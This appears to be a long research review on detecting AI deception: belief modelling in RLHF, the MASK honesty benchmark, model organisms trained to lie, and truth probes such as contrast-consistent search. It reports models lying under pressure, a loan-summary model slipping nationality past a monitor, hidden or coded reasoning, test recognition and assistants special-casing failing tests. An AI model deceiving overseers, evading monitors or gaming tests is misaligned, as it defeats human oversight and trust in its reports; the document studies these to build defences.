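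### Beliefs about features

No real evaluator has a credence in every possible sequence of events behind a log of several thousand lines. She is more likely to ask herself a few questions, such as whether the program runs and whether it is safe. Lang and Forré therefore describe her beliefs in terms of features, which are the properties of a run that she cares about. Each feature has a value to her, and the return of a run is

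return = sum over features of (how strongly the run has the feature) × (the feature's value).

Her score for an observation has the same form, except that it uses what she believes:

score = sum over features of (how strongly she believes the feature is present) × (the feature's value).

Lang and Forré call the score the observation return. In their terms, a human belief model consists of the list of features, the rule for how strongly each run has them, the evaluator's beliefs about them given each observation, and any restrictions the developer can place on their values in advance. The developer uses the model and the scores to work out those values.

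The robot hand makes a good example with just two features, "grasped" and "only in front". Suppose that an evaluator sees one picture from the front. Her credence is 0.9 that the hand has grasped the ball and 0.1 that it is only in front, and she gives the picture a score of 0.9. If g is the value of grasping and f is the value of being only in front, then

0.9g + 0.1f = 0.9.

Many pairs of values fit this equation.

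| Value of grasping | Value of being only in front | Score for the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 |

Under the last pair, a robot would do best never to grasp the ball. Suppose the evaluator also sees a picture from the side, is certain that it shows the hand only in front of the ball, and gives it a score of 0. Then f is 0, so g must be 1. The scores now determine the return of every possible run, which is the condition for what Lang and Forré call a complete belief model. The evaluator may still be wrong about the first picture. If the hand was only in front of the ball in both pictures, the developer can give both runs a return of 0, although the evaluator gave one of them 0.9.

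But the developer has to know how confident the evaluator was. If the developer assumes a credence of 0.5 for the first picture instead of 0.9, the equation becomes 0.5g = 0.9, and grasping seems to be worth 1.8. The robot would still prefer grasping the ball to waving a hand in front of it, so the mistake might not show up in this task. If the robot instead had to choose between grasping the ball and pressing a button that the evaluator values at 1.5, it would wrongly grasp the ball.

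For credences over whole runs, Lang and colleagues prove a reassuring result. If there is no ambiguity, then small enough errors in the assumed credences lead to only small errors in the inferred returns. The error in the returns is at most

(error in the credences) × (size of the true returns) × (a factor that depends on the evaluator's beliefs).

That last factor can be large when observations tell the evaluator nearly the same thing. Replace the side view with another picture from the front, for which her credence in "grasped" is 0.8. With true values of 1 and 0, she gives it a score of 0.8. A developer who correctly assumes 0.9 for the first picture but 0.85 for the second will conclude that grasping is worth 1.1 and that being only in front is worth −0.9. An error of 0.05 in one credence has produced an error of 0.9 in one of the values. A clear view from the side is therefore worth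 more than many similar views from the front. (Lang and Forré leave it to later work to prove a result of this kind for features.)

Their examples also show that a developer can learn from an evaluator who makes mistakes, provided that she sometimes gets the same thing right. Suppose she misses a security flaw in a piece of code and gives the code a score of 1. If she never notices flaws, the developer can't infer from her scores what she thinks of them, and the scores would fit even a return function that rewards flaws. But suppose she notices the flaw in a similar piece of code and gives that code −4. The difference shows that a flaw is worth −5 to her, so the developer can correct the first score to −4 as well. To do this, the developer must be able to tell that the first piece has a flaw, which is demanding if the developer modelled the evaluator because nobody could check the code.

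### When the exact belief is unknown

Developers don't have a list of the features an evaluator cares about or a record of her credences. Lang and Forré show that a developer can sometimes do without them by using a belief model that covers the true one. A model does this if, for any values the evaluator might have, it can reproduce both the real returns and the scores she would give. If the model is also complete, the values that fit the scores will give the right returns.

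For example, a developer might distinguish between grasping the ball from the left and grasping it from the right, when the evaluator thinks only of grasping it. The developer's model can cover the evaluator's, because it can give both kinds of grasp the same value. But the extra detail can add ambiguity. Suppose the evaluator has a credence of 0.9 in "grasped", and the model divides this equally between left and right. If the side view fixes the value of being in front at 0, the scores now determine only that the values of the two grasps add up to 2, so they could be 1 and 1 or 2 and 0. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

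A developer can remove some of this ambiguity by assuming something about the evaluator's values. If she doesn't care which side the hand grasps the ball from, both values must be 1. Lang and Forré work through a similar case with a hand and a button on a grid of four squares. The evaluator looks from below, so she can see which column the hand is in but not which row. Without assuming symmetry, her feedback would fit a reward function that gives a positive value to pressing in one position and a negative value to pressing in the mirror image, because the two cancel out in her beliefs. Assuming that mirror images are worth the same removes the ambiguity. This assumption seems safe for a button, but an equally safe one would be harder to find for an essay or a business plan.

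### Letting a model stand in for the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model out of a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model. Its activations would take the place of the list of features. The procedure would be:

1. Give the model what the evaluator saw, and record its activations.
2. Train a linear probe on these activations to predict the evaluator's scores.
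3. Give the model the complete record of what happened, and use the same probe to score that.

In the robot hand example, the model would receive the picture taken from the front and, if all went well, its activations would represent the ball as probably grasped. The probe would learn to associate that representation with a high score. The complete record would show that the hand was only in front of the ball, so the same probe would then give a low score.

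This works only if the features the evaluator cares about can be computed as weighted sums of the model's activations. Lang and Forré cite a good deal of evidence that models represent many human concepts in this way. The model must also be capable enough to recognise those features in the complete record. For instance, if the evaluator cares whether a mathematical proof is correct, the model's activations must distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones.

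A harder requirement is that the activations in the first step reflect the evaluator's mistakes. This may be easy when she is mistaken only because she hasn't seen something, since the model won't have been shown it either. The procedure is then close to ordinary RLHF, except that the developer shows the reward model only what the evaluator saw while training it on her scores. This change is easy to make and seems well worth testing, but it would not solve the problem in the CUDA example, because the two kinds of success still look the same in the log.

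The procedure could give the wrong result when the evaluator sees everything but doesn't understand it. If the model detects a security flaw that she misses, its activations will represent the flaw while she gives the code a high score, and the probe may learn to treat flaws as something she values. Lang and Forré propose two ways to make the model's activations match her understanding. The developer could instruct the model to think about the code as a typical evaluator would, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training.

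They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and there are good reasons to doubt both ideas. An instruction might change what the model outputs without changing what its activations represent. Lang and Forré cite studies in which researchers could sometimes predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, even when the model output the opposite. They also cite contrary evidence that the activations of a model trained to predict people's behavior in psychology experiments could be used to predict people's brain activity during the same tasks. The earlier version would contain less knowledge than the finished model, but its gaps wouldn't necessarily match a person's. It might fail to detect an error that any programmer would spot, yet detect one that most would miss.

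The guarantees also assume that evaluators give each observation a numerical score, whereas RLHF usually asks them to compare two. Comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. Lang and Forré say this would be harmless if the features' total strength were always the same, but that isn't normally true of foundation models' activations, so the guarantee fails. They can't say how much the failure would matter in practice.

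They describe the proposal as preliminary and report no experiments with it. They suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs the experimenter has chosen, so that researchers can calculate the ambiguity and check whether the method recovers the right values. Success would show that the mathematics works with real activations, but not that the activations match the beliefs of real people. To test that, researchers would need an independent measure of what evaluators believe, and would face the difficulties with questions and payments described earlier.

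Developers can also try to prevent some of evaluators' mistaken beliefs. Lang and Forré cite a 2022 study in which AI-written criticisms of summaries helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive evaluations, in which people see everything, with many cheap ones in which they don't. Another approach is to remove the system's incentive to influence the evaluator. The evaluator could also ask the assistant whether it hid any errors, but this would help only if its answers reflected what it believes, and an assistant trained on the evaluator's approval might have learned to say no.

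## Does what a language model says show what it believes?

An auditor who doesn't trust an assistant to say whether it hid any errors can ask it the same question twice and compare the answers. She first asks neutrally, when the assistant has no obvious reason to lie, and treats the answer as its belief. She then asks again while pressuring it to answer differently. If the second answer contradicts the first, she counts the second as a lie.

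### Asking with and without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* turns this procedure into a test with 1,500 examples. Each concerns something that is easy to check, such as whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard run by one of the organisations behind the benchmark, explains how testers establish what a model believes:

1. They ask the question directly, three separate times.
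2. If the three answers agree, they ask two related questions.
3. If those answers fit too, they record the first answer as the model's belief. Otherwise they record that it has none.

They then give the model a prompt that pushes it towards a falsehood. In the mammoth case, the prompt might say that the model writes the zoo's advertising and that visitor numbers are falling. A second language model identifies what, if anything, each response asserts about mammoths. A program labels the response a lie if that assertion differs from the recorded belief. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic labels 86 percent of the time.

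The paper tested 30 models in use in early 2025. Under pressure, xAI's Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of the examples, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 percent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest, with rank correlations of 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

Some later models score much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that reproduces results from Anthropic, gives figures for three models from 2026.

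| Model | Examples without a lie | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 37.0% | *The MASK Benchmark* |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | *The MASK Benchmark* |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 95.3% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |

Different organisations ran these tests, so small differences between their results mean little. The improvement also doesn't extend to every developer. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post previewing one person's tests of seven newer models, reports that most still fit the old trend, but two were much more honest than that trend would imply.

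The score counts every response that isn't a lie, including evasive ones and those where the model had no recorded belief. Scale Labs points out that a model can therefore score higher by having unclear beliefs. For example, two models might each lie half the time when they have a belief. If the smaller one has consistent beliefs on 60 questions out of 100, it tells 30 lies and scores 70 percent. If the larger one has consistent beliefs on 90, it tells 45 lies and scores 55 percent. *The MASK Benchmark* found that larger models gave consistent answers more often, so this effect could explain part of the negative correlation.

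Details like this matter because developers have tied decisions to the scores. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, xAI set a 50 percent limit on dishonesty in this test. A week later it announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI explained that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

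### Belief in an answer and commitment to it

A tester who wants more than a yes or no could ask a model how confident it is in its answer. But confidence can mean two things. A barrister may be confident that she can defend a client, yet doubt that he is innocent. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, therefore asked models two questions about each answer they gave. One was how likely the answer was to be factually correct, and the other was how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. They call the second "commitment" and define

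gap = commitment − reported belief.

The researchers tested three models whose weights anyone can download. In one condition, they asked the models for false answers that appeared honest. On a set of ethical dilemmas, Qwen3-32B then reported an average commitment of 0.44 to its deceptive answers but a belief of 0.07. When the researchers also told it to report the highest confidence it could justify, commitment rose to 0.85, while belief was 0.05.

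The gap between commitment and belief was smaller when nobody had asked for a falsehood. In tests that put models under pressure, Qwen and a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, sometimes gave deceptive answers. On average, they reported more commitment than belief for these answers and slightly less commitment than belief for the others. People also seem to respond to whatever commitment measures. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they said they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher commitment in 78 percent of comparisons.

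Reported belief was the better warning sign. In Qwen's responses to DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios with conflicting pressures, a randomly chosen deceptive answer has a lower reported belief than a randomly chosen non-deceptive one about 88 percent of the time. For GLM the figure is 72 percent, and guessing would give 50. This is useful because an overseer can get a model's reported belief just by asking. But the non-deceptive answers include true ones as well as honest mistakes, and a well-informed model would rate true answers above false ones anyway. The figures therefore don't show how well reported belief would separate lies from honest mistakes in the hypothetical audit of a hundred false statements.

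A bigger doubt is whether these reports would help against a system determined to deceive its overseer. The models were candid when asked whether their answers were correct, even though some had instructions to make those answers convincing. Such a system would do better to also claim a high belief that its answers were correct. Asad and colleagues describe their results as findings about what models report, not about verified internal beliefs.

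They also tested whether the models gave low ratings because they were playing a role, by showing them their own answers in a new conversation without the original instructions. On average, Qwen and GLM gave ratings between 0.16 and 0.56 to answers in which they had been deceptive without being asked to, and between 0.77 and 0.81 to their other answers. So the original instructions can't fully explain the low ratings. But the models could read the answers they were rating, so any other well-informed reader might have given similar ratings.

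### Can a model report its own states?

Reporting what one believed while giving an answer requires introspection, unlike judging afterwards whether the answer is true. It is hard to design a test of introspection that a model can't pass by reading the transcript. *The MASK Benchmark* followed GPT-4o's responses with a question inviting it to drop its persona and say whether it had been honest. Excluding evasive responses, its replies agreed with the labels 84 percent of the time. Asad and colleagues showed Qwen its own deceptive responses with a definition of deception, and it recognised at least 88 percent of them. In both cases, the model might have remembered nothing and compared the text with what it knew.

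Predictions are harder to fake in this way. Asad and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of choosing an unethical option. They then gave the original and the copy pairs of responses, one deceptive and one not, and asked each model which one it would be more likely to give. On the ethical dilemmas, the original picked the deceptive response 9 percent of the time and the copy 48 percent. The training examples did not describe the model's own behaviour, so the copy's answers may show a limited form of self-knowledge. But the copy may just have picked the response it now preferred.

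The reliability of introspection also varies between models. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found it unreliable in Llama 3.3 70B, the model researchers have most often used to build systems that lie on purpose. Some models also deny abilities that they clearly show elsewhere. If a model doesn't know it has the ability, its denial is an error, much like the sincere but wrong explanations Nisbett and Wilson's subjects gave for their own judgements.

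### Three other explanations for a contradiction

Suppose a model says one thing when asked neutrally and another under pressure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this may not be strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief for some further purpose.

A language model's behaviour may be a conditioned response. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided whether to grant the loan. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries in more critical language, which got the information past the monitor. It may have planned this, or training may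 have strengthened a habit of using harsher words for some nationalities without the model being aware that the words were a signal. Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely in such a narrow task, but say that finding out would take further work.

Researchers could investigate by changing what the model has reason to believe, for example by telling it that the monitor is switched off or that the second copy already knows each applicant's nationality. A model that was using the code as part of a plan should then stop, whereas one using it out of habit would probably continue. This is the same kind of test as asking whether the salesman would still lie if the customer were certain to buy. It works only if the model believes what the researchers tell it.

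A second possibility is that the model is playing a role. In one MASK example, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident. When the president asked whether the documents were secure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. MASK counts the reply as a lie. Gemini was never asked neutrally about the documents, because in about a quarter of MASK's examples the prompt supplies the relevant fact and the testers assume that the model believes it. Gemini more likely treated the scene as fiction, in which case it was not lying to anyone.

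The developers of MASK tried to leave out obvious role play and silly examples. Smith and colleagues checked how well this worked by asking several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Most of the models judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The models usually dropped their characters when told they could stop role-playing.

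The third possibility is that the prompt changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. When asked neutrally, Gemini says that Google made it, so the standard procedure would treat "I am Qwen" as a lie. But they found it very hard to get Gemini to abandon the claim, although convincing evidence could persuade it to. Gemini gave up its assigned identity more easily when told to pretend to be Qwen, or to be an obviously fictional character, which suggests that it was not just following instructions faithfully. They conclude that the prompt had probably given Gemini a false belief about itself.

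This conclusion is reasonable, and it shows a weakness in comparing answers from different conversations, because the speaker's beliefs may have changed between them. A driver who says in the morning that a bridge is open and in the afternoon that it is closed may have heard the news in between. A language model may know nothing about its situation beyond what is in the prompt, and Smolin and Wilder found that a model's apparent beliefs can change even as it reasons about a single case.

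MASK scores can still be useful. A model that writes disinformation when prompted can harm people whether or not it was playing a part. A score averaged over many examples can also be used to compare models even if some of the labels are wrong. The three explanations are a much bigger problem for testing a lie detector, which requires knowing which individual answers were lies.

### Why animals are easier to read

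People infer animals' beliefs with some success, even though animals can't answer questions. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually be fairly sure what an animal wants, because animals mostly want to eat, mate and avoid danger. So if a hungry fox digs under a particular tree, it probably believes there is food there, since it wouldn't make the effort for no reason.

Nobody knows what goals, if any, a language model has in an ordinary conversation, so we can't start from its goals. Doing well in training explains how the model came to be as it is, but not what it wants, just as foxes evolved by leaving many descendants without thinking about descendants. The model's beliefs are unknown too, and less stable than an animal's. We have only its actions to go on, and nearly all of them consist of talk.

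We often catch people lying because their actions contradict what they say, as when a fan bets against the team she claims will win. A chatbot that says a bridge is open in one conversation and closed in another has only made two conflicting statements, and neither has consequences for it. An agent that uses software gives better evidence, because it also acts. If a coding assistant reports that a program works but adds a special case to get it past a failing test, the change to the code suggests that the assistant knew about the failure.

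### Ways round the problem

Researchers have suggested several ways to get reliable examples of lying. One is to ignore the model's intentions and look for any statement it believes to be false. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector for them could be powerful because an auditor could question a suspicious system and run the detector on its replies.

But Smith and colleagues argue that the three difficulties return in new forms. A pirate in a story can say false things without anyone lying, and a prompt that changes a model's beliefs can lead it to say something false sincerely. Training can also make a model say false things in response to a cue. Asad and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Without the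 trigger, the models usually answered correctly, which suggests that they knew the truth. Yet when the trigger was a woman's name, versions of Gemma and Qwen gave their false answers an average belief of 0.84 and 0.87. Asking for their belief doesn't reveal a lie, whether the models had learned that the name changes which answer is right or had one reflex to give the wrong answer and another to endorse whatever they had just said.

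### Using the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to act on a hidden belief that the user is female, and to deny it. When asked whether the user was male or female, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female but should deny this. It then told the user that it had no information about their gender, which was clearly not what it believed.

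Smith and colleagues accept labels of this kind for current models, but they worry about the cases these labels miss. If a model deceives someone without writing down its plan, a researcher who relies on its written reasoning will label the answer honest. A detector could then score perfectly by detecting only written plans, and researchers wouldn't know whether it could detect unwritten ones. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how a model arrived at its answer.

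*Did you lie?* illustrates the first point. Cooney and colleagues gave a separate model, GPT-5.5 Pro, the transcripts of their lying models, including their reasoning, and asked it to spot the lies. Its average accuracy across lies and honest answers was 82 percent, better than any other method they tried. But they had kept only the transcripts in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, which favoured a judge that could read the reasoning. The models also had not been told to hide anything in their reasoning.

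Future models may need to write down less of their reasoning because they can do more of it internally for each word they produce. They may also be able to write in a code that overseers can't read, or reason in some form other than ordinary language. A model that wanted to avoid detection would have a motive to do any of these, so labels based on written reasoning are least reliable for the systems that most worry safety researchers.

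### Training a model to hold a known belief

Another option is to train a model to lie about beliefs that are known in advance. Researchers call a model that they have deliberately trained to have a particular trait a "model organism". But training usually rewards what a model says, and a model can learn to say something without believing the opposite. As Cooney and colleagues put it, a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may have learned the sentence as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and, for most of them, found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

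They tried to do better with 13 new models, including the one that hides its belief about the user's gender. For each, they wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour, collected the answers a model gave while following those instructions, and had another model correct the answers slightly. They then trained the original model on these answers without the instructions, so that it learned to behave that way unprompted. Because the training data included the reasoning, a model might learn to write "I know the user is female" without the sentence reflecting a belief.

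To check, they gave the models tasks that used the belief without mentioning it. One asked for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", in which the ending of a word depends on the speaker's gender. In 60 percent of such tasks, the models built on Qwen 3.5 assumed the gender they had been trained to assume, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78 percent. A model from an earlier study that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed the user was male 23 percent of the time. Even a model that held the belief firmly wouldn't need it for every task, so there is no reason to expect 100 percent.

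This is fairly good evidence, because the belief affects something other than the answer we doubt. The evidence doesn't rule out a broad habit of using feminine endings, but a habit that carries over to many unfamiliar tasks starts to look like a belief on most of the accounts described earlier.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in this approach. Showing that a model believes something it denies is itself a way of detecting a lie, so researchers can only build model organisms whose lies they can already detect in some setting. A model that denied a belief and never revealed it in any other way might be the hardest test for a lie detector, but nobody could show that it held the belief and so belonged in the test.

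Researchers can also try to implant a belief. They generate many documents, such as news reports and encyclopedia entries, from an imagined world in which some claim is true, and train the model on them. They could then train it to deny the claim. Smith and colleagues had hoped that this would solve their problem, since researchers would know what the model believed, having put the belief there themselves. However, they report that Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that the method works only some of the time, and less well for implausible claims.

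Researchers still have to check whether the belief took hold, and they must use the same kinds of questions and tests as for any other belief. Suppose they train a model on reports that a certain town's bridge opened in 1932. If the model believes this, it should also say that the bridge is older than one from 1950 and object to a story in which someone crosses it in 1920. A model that only repeated the date would fail at least some of these tests. The check becomes harder after the researchers teach the model to deny the date, because a model that hides the belief well won't show it in its answers. Beliefs with practical consequences, like the one about the user's gender, are easier to confirm, but they are only a small part of what a model might lie about.

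### Cases from real use, and hoping for the best

Researchers could collect examples of strategic deception from systems doing real work instead of building them. These systems take actions, which makes their beliefs easier to infer, and their behaviour matters in its own right. But real cases have more possible explanations than laboratory ones. An assistant that overstates how well a program works may be trying to deceive its user, or it may have learned that confident reports get higher scores from an automatic grader, or misread the test results. Smith and colleagues think such cases are worth studying and preventing whichever explanation is right, but they doubt that many could serve as clear examples of strategic deception.

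A researcher might also train a detector on simple lies and hope that it works on sophisticated ones. Machine learning methods often work beyond the cases they were trained on, and Smith and colleagues don't claim that this one would fail, but they object that nobody could tell whether it had worked. A company deciding whether to withdraw a model because a detector flagged it would want evidence that the detector works on that kind of deception, and gathering that evidence would require trusted examples. There is also some evidence that the detector wouldn't work, since Cooney and colleagues found that several detectors that worked on models told to lie did much worse on models trained to lie.

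How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two aims. The first is to use a detector as one clue among many in an investigation, where it can help even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying, or if some of its test labels were wrong. The second is to claim with at least 95 percent confidence that a model doesn't believe it has some harmful goal. They think the first aim is plausible and the second is far out of reach with present methods. That seems right, given how uncertain the labels are even for models that researchers built themselves.

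### When the model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to write various prompts. For the MASK prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer, but it rarely did so for prompts from real applications. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about that model, Zvi Mowshowitz says the model mentioned being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, although one of Anthropic's measures gave the opposite result.

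A model that recognises a test could bias the results in either direction. It may tell the truth in order to look honest and score better than it deserves, or take the scenario for a game, play along and score worse. If it recognises the neutral questions as part of an honesty test, it could also choose answers that make its later statements look consistent. Asking the model whether it noticed the test may not show whether it did, because the question can draw its attention to signs it had overlooked.

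## Can a model's beliefs be read from its internal activations?

A model that recognises an honesty test can change its answers, but developers can record the numbers it computes before it answers. If some of those numbers reflect what the model takes to be true, developers could check its beliefs without relying on what it says.

### How a probe works

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe how a language model processes text. Given a sentence such as "The earth is round", it goes through these steps:

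1. The model splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. A series of layers updates these lists. Each layer can use information from earlier tokens but not from later ones.
3. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the final token to estimate how likely each possible next token is.

These lists are the model's activations. The list for "The" can't reflect whether the sentence is true, because the model computes it without using the rest of the sentence. So researchers usually look at the list for "round" in one of the later layers.

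A single list can contain thousands of numbers, and nothing labels what they mean. A probe condenses them into one number. The simplest kind multiplies each activation a by a weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)).

Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which gives a p of about 0.88. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a sentence's activations lie along that direction.

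Researchers usually collect statements that people have labelled true or false, then adjust the probe's weights until its outputs match the labels. The language model doesn't change. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this in 2023 with 6,084 statements on six subjects, training each probe on five subjects and testing it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same with LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta, and added a set of statements about capital cities. Their probes were right between 69 and 97 percent of the time, depending on the subject and the layer.

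The failure on negated sentences mentioned earlier comes from this study. When the training data had no negated sentences, the probes were right about only 37 to 41 percent of a set of negated scientific facts, which is worse than chance. Given how well they did on the original facts, the probes would have been right a little under 20 percent of the time if they had ignored the negations completely, so they seem to have partly ignored them. After the researchers added the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

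More negated examples would probably fix this problem, but other properties would still go along with truth in any collection of statements that people can label. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to training a program on pictures of cows in grass and camels in sand. The program may learn to recognise grass, and then label a cow on a beach as a camel. A truth probe may similarly learn to recognise what most people believe or what textbooks say. Mistakes in the labels make this worse, because if the labels follow common opinion, a probe for common opinion will score better than a probe for truth. Azaria and Mitchell's data, for example, include the statement that humans have five senses, which is at least debatable.

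### Searching without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a probe that needs no labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and they thought few other features of a model's activations would have this structure. A probe that looked for it might therefore find what the model takes to be true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a set of yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". For example, one pair is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between them is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then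 trains a probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²,

where p⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ is its output for the "No" text. The left-hand term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, so the other term penalises the probe unless one of its outputs is close to 0.

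| Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so the method sorts the answers into two groups without establishing which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling was more accurate, though they describe a way to choose between the two that could, in principle, work without labels.

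The early results were encouraging. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. In one test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The model appeared to have the right answer internally but give a different one.

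Even if such a probe finds what a model believes, it can't show how strongly the model believes it. Suppose the model's credence in a statement is 0.6. A probe that outputs 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation has a loss of 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of almost zero. The loss therefore rewards exaggeration, like the payment scheme in which people earned more by claiming to be certain.

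### Other features with the same structure

The method assumes that few features besides truth are consistent across a statement and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on simple pairs, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Their probes had a very low loss but were only 50 to 57 percent accurate, where 50 is the lowest possible score. In two of the three layers they examined, the probes had mostly learned to recognise the word "not". In the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. Subtracting each group's average activation should have hidden this difference, but it didn't.

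A better way of hiding it might exist, but Levinstein and Herrmann also have a more general objection. The probabilities of any claim and its negation add up to 1, including those of "this is true and most people believe it" and its negation, "this is false or most people don't believe it". So a probe that tracks this combination is as consistent as one that tracks truth.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem covers any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For any rule h that assigns each question a 1 or a 0, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can output h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe therefore has a perfect loss even if h contains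 no information about the right answer.

The proof shows only that such probes exist. Training might still tend to find truth if truth were the most prominent feature in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tested which features it finds. In one experiment, they asked Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with either "banana" or "shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "banana" from "shed" perfectly.

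Such words are artificial, but real texts do contain opinions. In another experiment, each prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, that the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always misclassified because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the probes predicted her wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics.

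Farquhar and colleagues also compared contrast-consistent search with a standard technique that finds the direction in which the activations differ most, without using logic. The two agreed far more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would have. This suggests that the consistency conditions had little effect on the result, and that the method mostly finds whatever is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference between the texts, and that the original method relies on the next most salient difference being knowledge.

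These experiments used models that are now old, and the distractions were deliberate. A later method could add more conditions, such as consistency across "and" and "or", which would rule out "banana", but Farquhar and colleagues expect that any such method will still confuse the model's own beliefs with beliefs it attributes to others. Representing what a political party, a religion or a famous person thinks helps a model predict text from the internet, and these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as its own. Burns has suggested that a model might contain few such features, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one, but this seems optimistic for a model that can imitate thousands of people.

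### Translating or imitating

Labels would rule out some of these alternatives, but people can only label what they know. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem of finding out what an AI system knows when its outputs may not reveal it, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a developer uses questions whose answers people have checked to train a "reporter", which takes in the system's internal state and answers questions about it. She wants the reporter to put what the system knows into words, but a reporter that predicts what a person would say could give the same answers in training.

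In a hypothetical example, a system looks after a house, and a reporter answers the question "Is the cat in the living room?" People check the reporter's answers using a camera.

| What has happened | What the camera shows | Translating reporter | Imitating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is there | A cat | Yes | Yes |
| The cat has left | An empty room | No | No |
| The cat has left, and a burglar is playing an old recording through the camera | A cat | No | Yes |

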